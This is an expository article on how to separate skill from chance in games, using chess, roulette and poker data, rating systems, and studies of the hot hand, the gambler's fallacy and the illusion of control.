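# Skill and chance in chess, roulette, poker and startups

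## Skill, chance and the arithmetic of repeated play

Results in chess depend almost entirely on skill, those in roulette entirely on chance, and those in poker on both. People often compare business success to these games. A founder whose company has made a fortune may resemble a chess champion who won through ability, a gambler whose number came up at roulette, or a good poker player who had an advantage over the rest of the table but also needed some good cards. A single success fits all three descriptions. The differences show only when people play many times, so testing the claim that starting a company is like poker and not roulette requires the arithmetic of repeated play.

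### The three games

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces, and both can see the whole board. The position depends entirely on the moves they have chosen, not on chance. In roulette, a casino employee spins a wheel with 37 numbered pockets (38 on most American wheels), and players bet on where a ball will land. Their bets don't affect where it lands, and the casino pays winners slightly less than fair odds.

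In Texas Hold'em, the best-known form of poker, two players start each hand with compulsory bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is usually twice as large. Players take turns posting these bets. The dealer gives each player two cards face down, and a round of betting follows. A player may fold (give up the cards and any money already bet), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise that bet. With no bet to match, a player may also check (stay in without betting). The dealer then turns up three cards that all the players share (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each stage.

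Players still in at the end show their cards, and whoever has the best five-card combination from their two private cards and the five shared ones wins the pot, which is all the money bet. Rarer combinations beat more common ones, so a flush (five cards of one suit) beats three of a kind, which beats a pair. But if everyone else folds earlier, the last player left takes the pot without showing any cards, so a bluff (a strong bet on weak cards) can win. Players call everything from the deal to the winning of the pot a hand, and they count winnings in big blinds to compare small games with large ones. In a cash game the chips are money and a player can leave at any time. In a tournament everyone pays an entry fee and plays until one person holds all the chips, and typically only the last tenth or so of the players win a prize.

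### Edge, expected value and variance

Skill is anything about a player that changes the results they can expect. It includes nerve and stamina as well as knowledge. Chance is the part of a process that no participant can control or predict, such as the order of a shuffled deck. Luck is the effect, good or bad, of chance on a single result. A mixed game is one whose results depend on both skill and chance.

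The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a Hold'em player has four hearts among her two private cards and the four shared ones, with one shared card still to come. Of the 46 cards she cannot see, nine are hearts and would complete a flush. The pot holds $100 and she must pay $20 to stay in. If a flush is sure to win and nobody bets again, calling gains $100 in 9 cases out of 46 and loses $20 in the other 37, so its expected value is (9 × 100 − 37 × 20) / 46, or about $3.50. She should call, even though she will lose her $20 about four times in five.

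A player's edge over the other players or the house is their expected gain of this kind per play. The variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean, so it measures how widely they scatter. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the results. For the call above, the standard deviation is about $48, some fourteen times the edge. Ratios of about this size are common in gambling, which is why a short record is such weak evidence of who plays well.

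### Two quantities and not one scale

A game can have more luck without having less skill, though it is natural to picture the two as opposite ends of a line. Duelist's *You Really Can't Win Them All* (1997), an essay in a games magazine, shows this with an invented game called rando-chess. The players play ordinary chess, but after each turn they roll two dice, and a twelve wins on the spot. They still need every skill that chess requires, but the game has much more luck. A twelve comes up once in 36 rolls on average, so in a game of forty moves a side the dice would end the contest before the last move about nine times in ten. Rando-chess therefore rewards skill less than chess does.

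Greg Raymer, who won the 2004 World Series of Poker main event, makes the same point in *Luck Vs. Skill* (2021) by drawing skill and luck as the two axes of a graph. Noughts and crosses is near the corner where both are low, because a young child can learn to play it perfectly and it involves no chance. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, reproduce a table with examples of the other three combinations, in which chess is high in skill and low in luck, slot machines are the reverse, and poker is high in both.

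Writers disagree about whether chess is low in luck by definition or only by degree. The Duelist essay counts as luck anything that stops a player from predicting the outcome, which gives chess some luck whenever the players are close in strength. Gilbert and Wells also reject a definition confined to dice and cards, because it would class rock-paper-scissors with chess as a game without luck, although novices regularly beat experienced players at it. They also count lapses of form and the draw of opponents as luck. The narrow meaning of chance is clearer for describing a game's rules. But a table of results can't distinguish a blunder that will not recur from a bad card, so any measurement from results will capture luck in the wider sense.

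Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, give the two quantities a mathematical form. If the stronger player's score exceeds the weaker player's by *s*, the stronger wins with probability

*p* = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β*s*)).

One can read this as a two-stage contest in which a coin toss decides the winner with probability α, and otherwise the players meet in a game of skill. The value of α is 0 for chess, where an infinitely good player always wins, 1 for roulette, where skill makes no difference, and somewhere in between for poker. At α = 0.5, even an infinitely good player would win only 75% of the time. The second quantity, β, is the depth of competition, meaning the number of skill levels between two typical competitors. Two players are one level apart if the better one wins 73% of games played without the coin toss.

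α and β are separate in theory but hard to tell apart in practice. When Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to records of chess, tennis, Scrabble and other contests, for most of them they could neither rule out α = 0 nor estimate α precisely. Most sporting contests pair people of similar strength, and among such people a lot of luck produces much the same wins and losses as a small range of skill. The depth also depends on who enters, so a tournament for international masters has few levels even if chess as a whole has many.

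### The square-root law

Suppose each play of a game has an edge, or expected gain, of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and that the plays are independent. After *n* plays, the expected total gain is *n*μ. Variances of independent results add, so the total has a variance of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of √*n* × σ. The expected gain therefore grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*. Their ratio, √*n* × μ/σ, is how many standard deviations above zero the player can expect to finish.

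A player who wins 52% of even-money bets of one unit has an edge of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 units per bet. The standard deviation of each bet's result is almost exactly 1 unit.

| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 400 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 4.0 | over 99.9% |

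The last column is calculated from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which in effect counts half of all ties as wins. After exactly 100 bets, the player is ahead 62% of the time, level 7% and behind 31%. So nearly a third of players with a real advantage would have a losing record at that point, and many of them might quit, thinking they had no talent.

The scatter that luck causes in the total grows with the number of plays, from 10 units in the second row to 50 in the fourth, but the expected gain grows faster. Because the ratio is proportional to μ but only to the square root of *n*, a player with half the edge needs four times as many plays to reach the same certainty. Someone who wins 51% of bets needs 10,000 bets to be 98% likely to be ahead. Roulette players have a negative edge, so by the same formula they become more and more likely to be behind as they keep betting.

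This arithmetic assumes that plays are independent. Poker hands come close, because the dealer shuffles before each one, but in many other contests one result affects the next. If every pair of plays has a correlation ρ, then *n* plays carry only as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, estimated ρ at about 0.074 for professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game in which the winners of a round can buy better weapons for the next. At that correlation, the 15 rounds of a half are worth about 7 independent ones, and a half of any length would be worth at most 1/ρ, or about 13 or 14.

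Much smaller correlations still matter in long records. With ρ at 0.01, the 2,500 bets in the table would be equivalent to about 96 independent bets, and the chance of being ahead would fall from 98% to about 65%. Shared conditions have this effect in any field where a good year is good for everybody, and adding more plays under the same conditions does little to reduce it.

When plays are dependent, shortening a contest also weakens it less as a test of skill, because the plays removed were partly redundant. Counter-Strike's publisher made it possible to test this in September 2023 by cutting halves from 15 rounds to 12. If rounds were independent, the square-root law implies that a half would lose 10.6% of its power to separate strong teams from weak ones. With the estimated correlation, Parshakov puts the loss at 5.2%. The measured loss over four years of matches was 10%, which is statistically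 compatible with the 5.2% estimate. In the ten months around the change, however, it was 35%, which is too large to be compatible, so something other than length must account for the excess. The new rule came with a new game engine that altered movement, weapons and the in-game economy, and the data cannot show which of these changes was responsible.

### Splitting the variance of results

The same reasoning applies to a whole group of players. Each player's observed result is *X* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is the result that the player's skill would produce on average and *e* is luck. If luck is unrelated to skill, the variance of the results is the sum of a skill part and a luck part: Var(*X*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*e*). Nobody observes *s* directly, but one can often calculate the luck part and subtract it from Var(*X*) to estimate the skill part.

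If a team wins each game with probability *p*, the variance in its win rate due to luck is *p*(1 − *p*)/*g* after *g* games. *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports* (2021), a study of English professional rugby, applies this with *p* = 0.5 and a season of 22 games, and gets 0.0114. The square root is about 0.107, so luck alone would spread evenly matched teams by about two or three wins either side of eleven. The study then divides the remaining variance between ability and effort. When "skill" is defined as whatever remains after subtracting luck, it may therefore include other things, such as effort.

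Whether a game is mostly skill or mostly luck depends on how long people play. Suppose the true win rates in a population of bettors average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that the 52% player is a fairly ordinary member of the better half. The skill variance stays at 0.0004, while the luck variance after *n* bets is 0.25/*n*. After 100 bets, luck accounts for 86% of the variance between records and skill for 14%. The shares are equal after 625 bets, and skill accounts for 80% after 2,500. The shares also depend on who is betting, because a group drawn only from the best players would vary less in skill, and luck would then account for more of the difference between their records.

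A different approach is to measure how much of the variance in a game's outcome the chance events themselves cause. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) develops such a measure, but shows that the chance share can be zero even in a game where luck matters a great deal. Guessing a coin toss, for example, is all luck, yet the coin taken alone explains none of the variance, because either player may have called heads and so heads favours neither on average. A chance share above one half would therefore be enough to show that a game is predominantly one of chance, a question courts have considered about poker, but a low share would not show that it is predominantly one of skill.

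### Persistence and regression to the mean

Often, and usually outside games, no one can calculate the luck part in advance. The persistence test instead compares results from the same players over two periods. If the second period's results are *X*′ = *s* + *e*′, with the same skill and fresh luck, the two periods share only *s*. The correlation between them therefore equals Var(*s*)/Var(*X*), the share of the variance due to skill, which statisticians call the reliability of the measure. If results are all luck, the correlation is zero and last year's winners do no better than anyone else this year, while if they are all skill, the ranking repeats exactly.

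Regression to the mean follows from the same equation. With reliability *r*, the best forecast of a player's next result is the group average plus *r* times the player's distance from it. Among the imaginary bettors above, *r* is 0.14 after 100 bets, so those who have won 60% of their first hundred should win about 51.4% of the next, even though their skill hasn't changed. An extreme record usually reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over. For the same reason, the worst performers will improve after training or a change of manager even if neither has any effect.

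Baseball provides a recent example with unusually good data. An at-bat, a batter's official turn, ends either in a strikeout or in a ball he has hit, which may or may not get him safely to a base. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (Albert, 2026) splits the batting average into the rate at which a hitter avoids strikeouts and the rate at which his other at-bats become hits, which Albert calls the finishing rate. The sample was the 256 major-league players with at least 300 at-bats in 2025.

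Albert first ran the persistence test over 19 pairs of consecutive seasons between 2004 and 2025, using players with at least 300 at-bats in both seasons. The median correlation was 0.86 for avoiding strikeouts, 0.44 for finishing, and 0.44 for batting average as a whole. He then estimated the reliability of the first two rates from the 2025 season alone, by comparing the spread of talent with the noise expected from that number of at-bats. Reliability was 0.91 for avoiding strikeouts and 0.37 for finishing. The noise was almost the same for both, but the standard deviation of talent, on the scale he used, was 0.368 for avoiding strikeouts and 0.088 for finishing. The two methods use different information and give nearly the same answer, which is good evidence that the split measures something real.

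Aaron Judge had the highest average of the four hitters Albert discusses, with a finishing rate of 0.470 against a league figure of 0.334. The simple forecasting rule, with a reliability of 0.37, would put his true rate at about 0.384. Albert's model, which also accounts for his strikeouts, puts it at 0.380 and lowers his rate of avoiding strikeouts only slightly, from 0.704 to 0.699. Albert notes that the finishing rate is partly skill, because some players hit the ball harder and at better angles. But most of the difference between hitters' finishing rates in a single season will be gone by the next.

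### Persistence without skill

The test assumes that luck in the second period is independent of luck in the first. If it isn't, success can persist among people or firms of identical ability, and *r* will overstate the part due to skill. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of models of business performance, describes several ways this happens.

Luck accumulates. Suppose a firm's stock of resources follows a random walk, going up or down each year by a random amount that adds to the previous changes. Over ten years, the firm has a 35% chance of spending every year on the same side of its starting point. The even split one might expect, with five years above and five below, is the least likely outcome, with a probability of 6%. After a good first year, the firm returns to its starting point only if it suffers losses at least as large as that gain. Denrell, in *Random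 Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004), used this result to show that lasting differences in profit are likely even among firms that began identical. A long run of high profits is therefore weaker evidence of superior management than it seems.

Success can also raise the odds of further success. The standard model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100% and depends largely on the first few draws.

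Research grants seem to work a little like this. *The Matthew effect in science funding*, by Bol and colleagues, compared young scientists of nearly equal merit whose proposals scored just above or just below the cut-off for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council, weighting the data so that winners and losers matched on age, record and other observable traits. Winners again had more research income later, but overall they published no more and were cited no more than losers. Among women, however, those with an award were cited more than those without. The early grant may have improved these women's work or its reach, in which case early luck led to a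 real difference in performance.

Failure also distorts records by removing people from them. Suppose firms gain and lose resources by chance and close when they run out. Most firms that survive for many years will have built up large reserves through luck, so they are unlikely to close in the following year. An observer would see older firms fail less often and might credit experience, even though no firm in this model learns anything.

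## Roulette, and the skill people see in chance

The arithmetic for roulette is the same as for the bettor who wins 52% of the time, but the roulette player's edge is negative. A single-zero wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green zero. A one-unit bet on red wins one unit in 18 cases out of 37 and loses one in the other 19, so its expected value is (18 − 19)/37, or −2.7% of the stake. The second zero on most American wheels makes this −2/38, or −5.3%. On a single-zero wheel, a bet on one number pays 35 to 1 and wins once in 37 spins on average, so its expected value is (35 − 36)/37, the same as for red. Its results vary more, with a standard deviation of about 5.8 units per spin, compared with about 1 for red.

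### A small disadvantage over many spins

Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, counted 904 spins in 18 hours at one roulette table in Reno, Nevada, or about 50 an hour. The table below assumes that pace and one-unit bets on red. The chances again come from the normal curve.

| Bets on red | Hours | Expected loss, single zero | Chance of being ahead, single zero | Chance of being ahead, double zero |
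|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.7 | 39% | 30% |
| 400 | 8 | 11 | 29% | 15% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 68 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 270 | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

More than a third of people who play for two hours at a single-zero wheel, making even-money bets, will leave with a profit, so true stories of winning at roulette are common. After 200 hours, only about one player in 290 will be ahead. Results vary more when players bet on single numbers, so the same disadvantage takes about 34 times as many spins to show. After 10,000 such bets, nearly a third of players would still be ahead.

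The casino takes the other side of every bet. *The Roulette Wheel* (Pfeifer, 2008), a teaching case based on the Reno data, reports 22,527 bets on numbers at that table in 18 hours. With so many bets, the square-root law turns a small edge into a nearly certain profit. It does the same for a good poker player, but more slowly.

Varying the stakes doesn't help, because every bet on a single-zero wheel loses 2.7% of the stake on average. Some betting systems still produce an impressive record. Suppose a player bets $1 on red, doubles the stake after each loss, stops at the first win and gives up after ten losses in a row. Each attempt earns $1 unless all ten spins lose, which happens about once in 784 attempts and costs $1,023. The average result is a loss of about 31 cents per attempt, yet 88% of people who make 100 attempts will win every time and could easily mistake this for skill.

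### Betting after a streak

In 1913 a roulette wheel in Monte Carlo landed on black 26 times in a row. After about 15 blacks, players started betting large sums on red, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, probably because they thought the streak couldn't last. The chance that any given 26 spins will all be black is about one in 137 million. But after 25 blacks, the chance of another is still 18 in 37, because earlier spins don't affect where the ball lands. Expecting a reversal in a case like this is the gambler's fallacy.

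People can also expect streaks to continue, and Sundali and Croson distinguish two forms of this belief. A player may think a number is hot and the wheel will keep producing it. Or she may think she is hot herself and will keep winning whatever she bets on, which is the hot-hand belief. The opposite of the hot-hand belief is that a person has a limited amount of luck and each win uses some of it up.

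Their data came from security video of 139 players, identified by their chip colours and the look of their hands. For each player, they estimated whether a number became more or less attractive after coming up unusually often, allowing for favourite numbers and for winning chips left on the table. They could make this estimate for 93 players, of whom 48 leaned towards the gambler's fallacy and 45 leaned the other way. Most of these leanings were weak, but 39 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five. So players did respond to past spins, but in opposite directions. They had no reason to respond at all, since the most frequent number came up 33 times and the least frequent 15 times, both within two standard deviations of the expected 24.

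Players also responded to their own results. After a win, 62 covered more numbers on average than after a loss, which fits a belief in the hot hand, and 32 covered fewer. The other 45 did not have both wins and losses to compare. In the statistical models, the split in favor of the hot hand narrowed to 53 players against 43, and only 18 of those effects were significant. *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand* (Croson and Sundali, 2005) used the same tapes to study the players as a group and found small but significant biases.

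How players responded to past numbers was related to how they responded to winning. Of the 89 players whom Sundali and Croson could classify on both, 42 avoided numbers that had come up and bet more after winning, while 32 favoured those numbers and bet less after winning. Only 15 fitted the other two combinations. Sundali and Croson suggest that the first group thought they could predict the wheel and saw a win as confirming their ability, while the second group attributed their wins to luck. The researchers could not interview the players to check this, and some players may have bet more after a win because they had more chips.

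Switching from one number to another doesn't change a player's expected loss, which is the same for every number, but covering more numbers after a win increases it, because the house keeps an average of 5.3% of each extra chip.

The gambler's fallacy can produce real winning streaks. Popular Science's *Are ‘Lucky Streaks’ Real* describes betting records in which the chance of winning the next bet was 49% after one win, 57% after two and 76% after six. The winners seem to have expected their luck to turn and chosen safer bets, which win more often but pay less. Anyone who counted their wins and ignored the odds would have seen success persist, even though the winners probably hadn't become better at betting.

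### Streaks from devices and from people

Some people expect a roulette wheel to reverse after a run of one color, but expect their own success to continue. In 2004 two psychologists, in London and Haifa, proposed that people learn both expectations from experience. Human performance often runs in streaks, since confidence and tiredness carry over from one attempt to the next. Many other sequences behave like drawing cards from a deck without putting them back, where each red card makes a black one more likely next time. On this account, people go wrong by applying these reasonable expectations to a wheel designed so that past spins don't affect the next one.

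To test the idea, 32 London undergraduates played 200 rounds of a computer roulette game with two equally likely colours. Before each spin, the students predicted the colour and rated their confidence, and they gained or lost 5p depending on the result. The longer a colour had been repeating, the less likely they were to predict it again. But the more predictions they had just got right, the more confident they generally were about the next one, and a run of wrong predictions lowered their confidence. The students thus expected streaks of colours to end and their own streaks to continue, although both sequences were random with even chances.

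In a second experiment, 33 students in Israel looked at series of 21 symbols and judged whether people or a chance device had produced each one. The choices were a basketball player's shots or coin tosses, a football team's scoring or roulette spins, and a tennis player's serves or die rolls. The symbol changed between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the series. Students tended to attribute the streaky series to people and the rapidly alternating ones to devices, though the pattern was weaker for the football team and the roulette wheel. They tended to credit human skill even when the symbol changed half the time, which is how often the results of a fair coin change on average.

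Another pair of researchers found a similar result that year by describing a streak to participants and varying its cause. The less random the cause seemed, the more likely participants were to expect the streak to continue. Later work suggests that people expect a random device's streak to reverse less reliably than they expect a streak with a less random cause to continue. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) reports six experiments that compared a random device, a person pursuing a goal and a market. The most common prediction was that the streak would continue, and only some participants showed the gambler's fallacy. That fits the Reno table, where players were about evenly divided.

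### Whether hot hands exist in sport

The hot-hand belief is certainly wrong about roulette. For about thirty years, most researchers thought it was wrong about basketball too. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University's teams take about 100 shots each, from where they would make roughly half. Players hit 49% of shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45% of those that followed three or more misses in a row, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

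Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found a mistake in this comparison. Toss a fair coin three times, write down each toss that comes straight after a head, and work out what share of those tosses are heads. Of the eight possible sequences, two (TTT and TTH) leave nothing to write down. The other six are equally likely:

| Sequence | Tosses after a head | Share of heads |
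|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Pooled together, the eight recorded tosses include four heads, which is the expected half. The bias arises because the average gives each sequence equal weight, so HHH, with two recorded heads, counts no more than HTT, with one recorded tail.

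The 1985 study averaged over players in the same way. For a player who takes 100 shots and always has a 50% chance of scoring, the expected difference between the shooting percentages after three hits and after three misses is −8 percentage points. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this player by player, which raised the average difference from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. The corrected difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players they could calculate it for. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points above the median one.

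Other controlled shooting studies also show a hot hand after correction. In a replication with Olympic players, who took 40 shots each, the correction changes the effect from −2 points to +18. The corrected effect is 8 points for 33 players in the NBA's three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two studies with at least 540 shots per player. The effect is smallest in the studies with the most shots per player, so 13 points may be too high for a typical player. Miller and Sanjurjo, however, argue that all these figures are conservative, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot.

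So players and fans were right that hot hands exist, though they may still overestimate them or see them where there are none. The statistical bias that needed correcting can also affect any study outside sport that takes many short careers, calculates each person's success rate after earlier successes, and averages those rates.

### The illusion of control

A roulette player who feels on a hot streak is treating guessing as a skill. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Langer proposed that this happens when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity or active involvement. People then feel more likely to win than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, participants cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In another, they received familiar or unfamiliar lottery tickets.

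Langer's best-known experiment sold office workers $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Clark and Wohl (2021) write that 27 people chose their ticket and 26 were handed one that matched a chooser's. She later asked them to sell the tickets back. Choosers wanted an average of $8.67 and the others $1.96, according to Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, and choosers were twice as likely to refuse to sell.

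The price measures how much people wanted to keep their ticket, not how likely they thought it was to win. Choosers may have liked the footballer they picked, or expected to regret giving up a ticket that went on to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) raised both possibilities and ran 17 experiments on choice with 10,825 participants. In one, people bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number they had either chosen or been given. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, both groups bet an average of 18 cents. When some numbers had a better chance of winning, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20, so the measure could detect a sense of control when it was justified.

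Choice did seem to matter in a few of the experiments. With a prize in one of three boxes, people who chose their box put their chance of winning at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% for people who were assigned one. But most participants rated all the boxes as equally likely to hold the prize. The gap came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier than others, and who could take their favourite only if they had a choice. Choosing a box did not make them rate their favourite any higher.

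Monson and colleagues repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who were given a box and 20.7% of those who made their estimates before either happened. Superstitious beliefs and symptoms of problem gambling predicted unequal estimates, but choosing a box did not.

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to Langer. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis, found an average effect of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. This is moderate to large, but it combines several supposed causes of the illusion and very different ways of measuring it. *The illusion of the illusion of control*, a 2015 post on a statistics blog, pointed to four replication attempts from twenty years earlier that had cast doubt on Langer's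 findings. *Click’n’Roll*, an economics experiment with real payments, let some participants control how a random risk was resolved and found no sign of the illusion. The average is therefore poor evidence for an effect of choice, which the biggest direct tests did not find.

The effect of early success is better supported. In another 1975 experiment, Langer and Roth arranged for some people to win more often at the start of a guessing game of pure chance, and these people rated their ability to predict the outcomes more highly. FORRT's replication database entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* lists two online repeats from 2022. Both reproduced the result, though the effect in the first was smaller than expected.

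The largest test involved no deception. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 12,000 people, most of whom guessed the results of fair coin tosses. Participants were asked how many of 20 further tosses they would get right. They should all have answered 10, because their earlier successes were luck, but each extra success raised the average answer by between 0.67 and 1.20, depending on the experiment. In two of the experiments the question came after five tosses, so taking the record at face value would have added 4 for each success. People in those experiments therefore discounted their records by at least 70%.

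In three of the experiments, participants chose between safer and riskier bets on their next five guesses, and those who had guessed well also took slightly more risk. Bad luck made people more pessimistic than good luck made them optimistic, especially when the coin was virtual. People who knew more about probability were less confident that they could predict the tosses, but their own results influenced them just as much.

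## Chess, and how much chance must be added to make it like poker

Ten wins at chess, unlike ten correct guesses about a coin, are a good reason to expect an eleventh against a similar opponent, but they don't guarantee it. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and the only thing decided at random is who plays White, which is a slight advantage. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the players. Nobody can calculate a whole game in advance, so even champions choose between moves they can't fully assess, and some turn out badly. Gilbert and Wells point out that skill changes slowly but performance can vary greatly from one game to the next. Skill also has several parts, so player A may usually beat B, and B usually beat C, while C usually beats A.

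### The Elo system

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed a rating system that allows for this uncertainty. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of ½. A lead of 100 Elo points raises the expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 60% wins, 32% draws and 8% losses. Apart from its scale, the curve relating rating lead to expected score is the one Jerdee and Newman use when their luck parameter α is zero. One of their levels of skill equals about 174 Elo points.

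After a game in which the player scores *S*, the new rating is

*R*′ = *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*),

where *K* sets how far a single result can move a rating. FIDE (2023) sets *K* at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

Suppose a player with a rating of 1800 and a *K* of 20 meets an opponent rated 2000, which gives her an expected score of 0.24. She gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points if she wins, gains 5.2 if she draws, and loses 4.8 if she loses. If both ratings are right, these changes average out to zero. If she is stronger than 1800, she will score more than 0.24 on average against such opponents, and her rating will rise until it matches her results. A larger *K* speeds up this correction but also makes the rating fluctuate more after lucky and unlucky games.

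The formula assumes that a 200-point lead gives the same advantage between two beginners as between two grandmasters. If that is false, ratings drift. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, therefore estimates the chances of each result from both players' ratings, not just the difference between them.

### Replacing chess results with coin flips

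Players' true ratings would all be the same in a game of pure chance and would spread out in a game where skill counts for a lot. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler built a measure on this idea in *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020). The first chapter of Lambrecht's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Empirical Game Theory* (2020), presents the joint study with full tables.

The three economists started every player's rating at zero and updated it after each match. They repeated this with different values of *K* and kept the one whose predictions had the smallest average squared error. The best *K* was 57.0 for chess but only 4.9 for two-player poker, because a single poker result is such weak evidence of skill that it should barely change a rating. They did not use *K* as the measure of skill, since it also depends on how much data there is and how quickly people learn the game.

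Skill is measured by the standard deviation of the fitted ratings. When every result in the poker records was replaced with a coin flip and the ratings were fitted again, the standard deviation among regular players fell below 0.015 points, so the method doesn't show skill where there is none.

The standard deviation of players' ratings can rank games, but it can't show whether a game is more than half chance without a definition of "half chance." To provide one, Duersch and his co-authors took their chess records and replaced the results of a randomly chosen half of the games with coin flips, keeping draws as frequent as in real games. They called the result 50%-chess. A game counts as predominantly chance if its spread of ratings is narrower than that of 50%-chess. Because chess results are themselves uncertain, they also simulated a stricter benchmark, in which a coin flip decides half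 the matches and the better player wins the rest.

The chess data were 4.25 million games played at normal speed between 2000 and 2016. The two-player poker data were 191,704 online no-limit Texas Hold'em tournaments from 2015 to 2017, each with a $3.50 entry fee. The tennis and Go records came from public databases, and the data for most of the other games came from a European website where people play for money. The table covers regular players, those with at least 25 matches. The "better player" is one standard deviation above the opponent. The last column gives the number of matches after which that player has at least a 75% chance of having won more than half.

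| Game (two players unless stated) | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's expected score in one match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Tennis | 218.8 | 77.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Simulated game, half coin flips | 122.8 | 67.0% | 5 |
| Tetris | 95.7 | 63.4% | 7 |
| Jewels (a tile-matching puzzle) | 48.8 | 57.0% | 23 |
| **50%-chess** | **44.9** | **56.4%** | **27** |
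| Rummy | 35.9 | 55.1% | 43 |
| Skat (a card game for three) | 29.4 | 54.2% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |
| Yahtzee | 20.8 | 53.0% | 127 |
| Crazy eights (a card game) | 15.2 | 52.2% | 239 |

Poker is well below the benchmark, and versions with six and nine players were similar, at 23.2 and 18.3. The economists had to replace about three in four chess games with coin flips to bring the spread of chess ratings down to poker's. With the simulated game, they had to replace about 85% of results. The share of skill in poker therefore depends on the benchmark, and is about 25% measured against chess and about 15% measured against the simulated game.

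Coin flips compress the spread of ratings more than proportionally, so poker counts as 25%-chess even though its spread is 13% of that of chess. This is partly because coin flips slow down the fitted rating updates. In 50%-chess the best *K* is 12.0 instead of 57.0, so players' ratings move away from zero much more gradually.

Poker still involves some skill. In the same records, a player's average past score predicted the next result in every two-player game tested, with a coefficient of 0.436 for chess and 0.182 for poker.

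### From 50.9% to 1,400 matches

An earlier version of the study, a 2017 working paper also called *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, covered all 58,806 people in its poker data, including those who had played only once. The standard deviation of their ratings was just 6.0 points, so a player one standard deviation better than an opponent would win 50.9% of their matches.

At 50.9%, the better player's edge is 0.509 − 0.491 = 0.018 wins per match, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. For a 75% chance of leading, the expected lead must be 0.6745 standard deviations above zero on the normal curve. The square-root law then gives √*n* × 0.018 = 0.6745, so *n* ≈ 1,404 matches. The working paper has 1,405. The 2020 version, which has slightly fewer players after the data were cleaned, has 1,471, although its winning chance also rounds to 50.9%. The edge is so small that an unrounded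 chance of 50.88% would be enough to explain the difference.

Among people who had played at least 100 tournaments, the better player's chance was 54.4%. This edge of 0.088 is about five times as large, so the number of matches falls by a factor of about 24, to 59, which is the figure in both versions. The 105 in the table is for the 2020 version's lower cut-off of 25 tournaments. Heidelberg University's press release, *Skat and Poker* (2020), rounded 105 to about a hundred games and described the better player as "75 per cent more likely" to have won more of them. A player with a 75% chance of being ahead is actually three times as likely to be ahead as behind.

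The figure falls so far mainly because ratings start at zero and need many results to move, not because regular players were playing a different game. The median person in the 2017 poker data had played one tournament, and at a *K* of 4.9 one result between equally rated players shifts a rating by less than 2.5 points. The updating rule implies that after 25 matches a rating has moved, on average, about 16% of the way to its true value in poker and 88% in chess. After 100 tournaments, a poker rating is still only about halfway there.

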